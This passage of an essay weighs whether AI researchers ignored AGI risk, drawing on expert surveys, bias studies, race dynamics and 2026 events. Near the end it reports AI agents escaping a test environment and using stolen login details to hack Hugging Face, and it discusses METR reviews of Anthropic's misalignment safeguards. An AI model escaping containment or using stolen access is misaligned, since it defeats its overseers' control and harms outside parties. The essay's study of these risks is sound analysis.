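A more plausible explanation for AI researchers in general is that superintelligence seemed far away. In 2016 Etzioni asked a group of them when it would arrive, and 67.5 percent chose "more than 25 years". He called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. Russell had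 himself answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, although he was worried about the risk.

Dafoe and Russell argued that a distant danger can still need work now. They wrote that, by Etzioni's logic, we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They also argued that experts can be badly wrong about how far off a development is. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In his response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted someone who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and defended his poll as "unique data". He did not defend the step from "more than 25 years" to "no threat", which seems hard to defend.

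A better argument based on AGI being far off is that early safety work may be wasted, because nobody knows what AGI will look like. Yampolskiy lists this among the objections he collected, as "AI Safety Can't be Done Today". Barrat unintentionally gave it some support in 2017, when he said that the rise of deep learning had surprised everyone who was thinking about AI. Anyone who had designed safeguards for the systems of 2011 would have had to redo at least some of them. This is a reason to postpone certain kinds of research, but it doesn't excuse people building AI from thinking about the danger.

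### Critics who had thought about it

The most serious objection to Barrat's explanations is Peter McCluskey's complaint that Barrat is not curious about why experts disagree. McCluskey says that Barrat dismisses critics as unable or unwilling to think clearly. McCluskey concedes that any one critic has usually neglected some part of the argument. In his experience, though, critics often do so because they have already rejected another step after some thought and concluded that the neglected part wouldn't change the answer.

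This reasoning can be sensible. Suppose a researcher believes that catastrophe requires a fast intelligence explosion, a machine with the wrong goals and the failure of every attempt to stop it. The chance that all of these happen can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If the researcher gives a fast explosion a 1 percent chance, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 percent however the debate about goals turns out, so the researcher has little reason to study that debate. If Barrat learned that this researcher had never read Omohundro, he could wrongly attribute it to bias.

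McCluskey thinks the book's weakest claim is that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours. He writes that a large fraction of the people who have worked on AGI consider this too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gives them no reason to reconsider. McCluskey names only one of them, Eric Baum, and his "experience" of critics is as hard to check as Barrat's interviews. But similar skepticism is documented elsewhere. In 2009, four years before Barrat's book, a panel of senior researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. It reported "overall skepticism" about an explosion and about large-scale loss of control, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes.

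Their doubts may still not have justified doing nothing. McCluskey himself asks whether people who see a 1 percent chance of the first AGI conquering the world should worry. If conquest meant extinction, 1 percent of the 6.9 billion people Barrat counts in his first chapter would be 69 million expected deaths, which seems worth some effort to prevent. A slow rise to superintelligence could also end badly if nobody used the extra time, so doubting a fast rise isn't enough to rule out the danger. McCluskey faults Barrat for hardly considering an AGI that takes years to become superhuman, which was the case most likely to persuade someone like David.

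### Bias on both sides

Even if the builders were biased, they could still be right. Carla reasons badly, but AGI might be safe anyway. People who warn of AI doom have also been accused of bias. The introduction to an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker presents him as arguing that their prophecies "spring from the worst of our psychological biases".

Roy-Stang and Davies review experiments that could support either side. In one, people read a description of a woman called Linda that suggested she was a feminist. 85 percent ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A replication found the error in 58 percent. Readers may make the same mistake with the Busy Child story, because each added detail makes it more vivid but less probable.

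Another experiment supports Barrat. Participants could bet on drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that was 90 percent red, or on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10 percent red. They consistently preferred the first bet, although its chance of winning is about 48 percent (0.9⁷), against about 52 percent (1 − 0.9⁷) for the second. People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen, so they may also underestimate the risk of losing control of an advanced AI, since there may be many ways for that to happen.

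These results come from laboratory tasks involving marbles and bank tellers. Roy-Stang and Davies ran no experiment on AI developers, and their claims about developers are mostly predictions, with suggested tests. One test concerns the bystander effect, in which people fail to act because nobody around them is acting. The effect would fit Barrat's description to Miller of a field where everyone knew about the risk and nobody worked on it. Roy-Stang and Davies propose asking people who see more than a 5 percent chance of catastrophe this century whether they think others are doing anything about it. They predict that those who think others are doing nothing will be the least likely to act themselves. But the survey would cover the general public, so it would not show whether the effect influences AI developers.

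They also note that researchers have identified more than 200 biases, some of them the same bias under different names. With that many available, Barrat or Pinker could find one to match almost any opinion about AI.

Yampolskiy's classification of sceptics has a related problem. His types include people who do not know the literature, people who have heard only weak versions of the argument, and people with a conflict of interest or a bias. He measures them against the "scientific consensus" of the AI safety community, many of whose members joined because they were already worried. Someone who studied the same literature and was not convinced has no obvious place among his types.

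His list of objections is fairer to the sceptics than his list of types. It contains thirteen technical objections, such as the claim that machines won't develop a drive for self-preservation unless someone programs it in, and only six that he classes as biased. But he counts kinds of objection, not the people who hold them, so we can't tell from the list how many builders were like David and how many were like Carla.

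## What surveys and later events show

Others surveyed AI researchers in the same years as Barrat's interviews, and their results don't depend on his memory or his choice of interviewees.

### Before the book came out

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in March 2009, 17 of whom were actively doing AI research. They estimated the probability of a negative outcome for humanity if the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, came from an open source project. They gave separate estimates for the US military and a private company.

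The estimates "diverged wildly". Four people, about a fifth of the group, put the chance above 60 percent no matter who built it. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, so most thought the danger depended partly on who built it first.

The survey's estimates of harm count against the idea that AGI builders had never considered the danger, but less than they seem to. Respondents could have given a probability without having thought about the danger before. A "negative" outcome could also mean different things. The questionnaire asked about a "strongly" negative outcome, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, but some respondents worried more about people misusing AGI than about AGI itself. The danger was also a side topic in the study. The abstract of the journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), covers timing, milestones, technical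 approaches and funding, but not the estimates of harm.

The conference programme is better evidence of what researchers thought earlier. AGI-09 ended with a full-day workshop on the consequences of success, included in the registration fee. The call for papers, in AGI-09's *The Future of AI*, included the question of whether smarter-than-human robots could take power and dominate human society. The announced events included a talk called "Unethical but Rule-Bound Robots Would Kill Us All" and a panel on whether AI might improve itself very suddenly. Some people no doubt skipped the day or enjoyed it as speculation. But the AGI builders put the question on their own programme four years before Barrat's book, and it would have been hard for attendees not to learn that some people were worried about it.

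Researchers outside that circle were more dismissive. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel emailed questions to AI experts and posted the replies on the community blog LessWrong. He interviewed 37 people, by the count in AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*. He asked for the probability of human extinction as a result of "badly done AI", which he defined as an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. Most respondents found extinction implausible, but the answers covered a wide range:

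| Researcher | Answer |
|---|---|
| Pat Hayes | Zero |
| Nils Nilsson | 0.01 percent this century |
| Tim Finin | 0.1 percent |
| Brandon Rohrer | Below 1 percent |
| Peter Gacs | Near 1 percent |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" soon after human-level AI |
| Michael Dyer | Certain loss of human dominance; survival up to the robots |

The question was conditional on someone having already built an unsafe AGI, so the belief that AGI was far off should not have lowered anyone's answer. But some respondents ignored the condition. Paul Cohen, for example, answered "near zero" from where he sat "today". Others rejected the question. Pei Wang, who was trying to build a general-purpose AI, thought it made little sense to talk about probability here, and asked what would have happened if the Wright brothers had first had to prove that aeroplanes were safe. He granted that AI could lead to extinction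 but did not think this was a reason to stop.

Kruel also asked some of them how awareness of AI risk compared with the ideal level. Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, said it was too low and named Omohundro among the people working on the problem. So he passed Barrat's reading test, or came close, but still put the risk at one in ten thousand. Finin thought awareness was about right, and Rohrer called it high.

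One batch of Kruel's interviews ends with eleven anonymous replies, mostly from people declining to answer. One wrote that the company that had bought their firm did not allow them to take part. Another did not feel comfortable answering for a public audience, and a third would be more forthcoming "in private in a bar". These replies modestly support Barrat's suggestion that employers and reputation kept people quiet, although several others said only that the subject was outside their expertise.

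Kruel's interviews aren't a reliable measure of how common each view was, because AI Impacts doesn't say how many people he wrote to. But they show that several well-known researchers had considered the danger, at least when asked, and thought it negligible. Stuart Russell was impatient with his colleagues at about this time, and wrote in a comment on another poll of experts that the field "needs to take itself seriously" (PT-AI, *Questionnaire Experts Comments*).

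### DeepMind's ethics board

Legg is the most important interviewee for Barrat's claim because he had co-founded DeepMind. NZEdge's *In the Head of AI Scientist Shane Legg* points out that he answered Kruel in 2011, a year after the company was formed. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen, and said awareness of it was too low. He also doubted anyone could do much about safety yet. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying, but expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI.

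When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, press reports said the founders had insisted on an ethics board to oversee Google's use of their technology. If so, the builders of one of the world's most serious AGI projects had thought about misuse or worse and made a safeguard part of the sale. They are a clear exception to the first step of Barrat's argument.

They are less clearly an exception to Barrat's claim that AGI will arrive without adequate safeguards. Google did not say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether it restrained anybody. Barrat could reasonably have said that a secret committee inside the company it oversees is a weak safeguard.

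### Two recent surveys

The surveys from Barrat's period are small and old. AI Impacts later ran much larger ones, and in one, roughly 40 percent of respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 percent. Two newer surveys are more directly relevant to Barrat's question, but at first they seem to contradict each other.

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, a response rate of about 10 percent. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were AI safety researchers. One of the survey's nine statements was that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 77 percent agreed or strongly agreed (78 percent in the abstract). Safety researchers agreed most strongly, but the average answer was 3.95 on a five-point scale among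 academics and 3.71 in industry, so the result doesn't depend on the safety researchers.

Many of the same people did not know the field's basic vocabulary. Field reports the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it:

| Concept | Never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem (making AI pursue human values and interests) | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 58% |
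| Instrumental convergence (very different goals leading to the same subgoals, such as self-preservation) | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (having AI pursue what people would want if wiser and better informed) | 77% |

Instrumental convergence is close to the argument by Omohundro that Barrat expected AGI builders to have read. In the survey results, 21 percent of respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better. The abstract mistakenly gives this as the share who "had heard of" it.

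The figures for safety concepts look worse than they are, because researchers specialise and many know little about neighbouring subfields. In the same survey, 43 percent were equally unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation, a standard idea in machine learning theory. Some researchers also know an idea without knowing its name. 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, an idea called instrumental convergence, but fewer than half as many knew that concept well.

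Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. Squaring that shows that familiarity accounts for roughly 5 percent of the variation in that answer. The influence could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

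The survey also tested more directly whether ignorance was the main cause of respondents' lack of concern. Respondents read one of four short texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts were by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a control by a Wired journalist, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. If ignorance were the main cause, the first three texts should have made respondents more concerned. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the texts had an effect. Only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each text, and five minutes of reading is not the same as studying an argument. Still, the result gives little support to Barrat's hope that informing people would change their minds.

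A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, without targeting any particular camp, and asked them the open-ended question "What worries you most about AI?" *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by Karanam that seems to date from October 2025, reports the results from 3,718 answers. Existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of them, or about 126. The alignment and control of AI, a separate category, accounted for 4.0 percent. Malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and jobs (7.1 percent) were all more common.

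Karanam sorted most of the answers by hand, so these categories depend on judgement. "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went under "safety" (1.6 percent), and fears of human disempowerment had their own category (1.0 percent). Adding these two categories and "advanced AI" (2.0 percent) to existential risk and alignment would give 12 percent at most, which is still a small minority but more than three times the headline figure.

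Both surveys can be right because researchers may agree with a worry that they would not raise themselves. A researcher might see a 5 percent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in thirty years and be certain that it is spreading false news now. She would agree if Field asked her whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but she would write "misinformation" if the London team asked what worries her most. The London question records only each researcher's greatest worry, so the answer in the title of Karanam's article, "Our survey suggests not", is stronger than the data support.

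It is just as easy to read too much into Field's 77 percent. In the same survey, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are "generally overstated" and 42 percent that AGI is too far away to worry about. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least about a fifth of the respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated, so they can't have been very concerned themselves.

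The surveys fit what Barrat told Miller in 2013, that people in the field knew of the risk but spent no time on it, better than they fit the page 158 claim about who had read what. They are seriously limited as a test of either claim because neither focused on AGI builders. Most of Field's respondents were academics, and the London survey covered AI researchers of all kinds. However, the London team found that existential risk came up about equally often in academia and industry.

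In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), David Krueger, an AI researcher who shares Barrat's concern, asks why so many researchers play down the danger. He has said that colleagues often did not know the arguments for it, and he admits that before deep learning took off in 2012 he did not expect human-level AI in his own lifetime. His testimony supports Barrat's claim that researchers were unfamiliar with the arguments, but it has the same defect as Barrat's interviews, because one worried person is judging what others know.

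### People who know and build anyway

By 2023, the leading AI developers could no longer plausibly be unaware of the risk. According to Slate Star Codex, the usual response around 2007 was to ask for someone who believed in it "besides random Internet crackpots". After Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk expressed concern, critics replied that no real AI experts shared it. But in May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined many prominent researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

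Barrat changed his account as the facts changed. In a preface to the 2023 edition of *Our Final Invention*, he welcomed the researchers who were now giving warnings and blamed company leaders for releasing AI without control over it. His 2025 book *The Intelligence Explosion* was no more hopeful, but it now blamed people who understood the danger.

Normalcy bias does not explain these people well. It should lead people to give low estimates of the danger, or none, and someone who signs a statement about extinction has not assumed that life will go on as usual. Legg, an early example, was trying to build human-level AI even though he thought the chance of extinction soon afterward might be as high as 50 percent.

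Competition explains the later events better. Suppose a builder thinks AGI has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe if a careless rival builds it first, and a 10 percent chance if her own company does. If she is sure that somebody will build it, she has a reason to join the race, because she thinks winning would halve the risk. Learning more about the danger might raise both estimates, but she will stay in the race as long as she thinks AGI would be safer if her company built it first. Legg foresaw part of this in 2011, when he told Kruel that awareness could be "a double edged sword", because governments and large companies might secretly panic and start an arms race.

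Her reasoning has two weak points. Every company can believe that it is the careful one, and they can't all be right, so she may be too optimistic about herself rather than about the technology. Her entry may also make the others hurry, in which case the 20 percent was never fixed. She also has a financial reason to find the argument convincing. But she has thought about the risk a great deal, and Barrat's 2013 description of researchers who hadn't read the papers doesn't fit her.

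### Safeguards in late 2026

The third step of Barrat's argument is harder to test, partly because it is conditional. He predicted a race without enough safeguards unless awareness changed, and it has changed. If the safeguards are still inadequate, his fear was justified, but he was wrong to think that a change in awareness would help.

The best evidence on one leading company comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their makers' intentions. Their best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report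 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

This supports Barrat on adequacy. Safety that comes from limited capability disappears as the models improve, and the makers of the Busy Child were safe in the same way when their machine was only at the level of a rat. The same evidence weakens the charge that safety is marginal, because Anthropic had written a long risk report and let outsiders criticise it. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. But an evaluator that needs the company's permission to publish is only partly independent, and this review was fairly light and based on the company's own report.

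METR had much more access for its second review, published on November 5. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is about AI that speeds up AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would begin. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. No AGI project had such a threshold in 2013. But a warning is useful only if the company notices it in time, and Anthropic's report did not acknowledge the possible crossing.

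The second event is a dispute at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen login details to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. In October it confirmed dismissing three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

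Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

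The case strongly supports the view that safety gives way when it conflicts with business if the researchers are right, but if OpenAI is right, it shows little more than a company enforcing its confidentiality rules. Outsiders can't yet tell which is true, because OpenAI has not said what information it believes they mishandled. Either way, the company employed people to work on the problem and invited an outside investigator, which is very different from the neglect Barrat described. The researchers also say they fear that the dismissals have discouraged open disagreement about safety. This could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds, since colleagues who don't know the details may become more careful about what they say.

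The third is a promise. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026 that, according to the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. So far this only slightly weakens the claim that safety is marginal. Fierce competitors have publicly accepted the same obligation, but it is voluntary. For OpenAI and Anthropic, which already employ safety researchers, the outside auditor is the more significant part. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to be in place.
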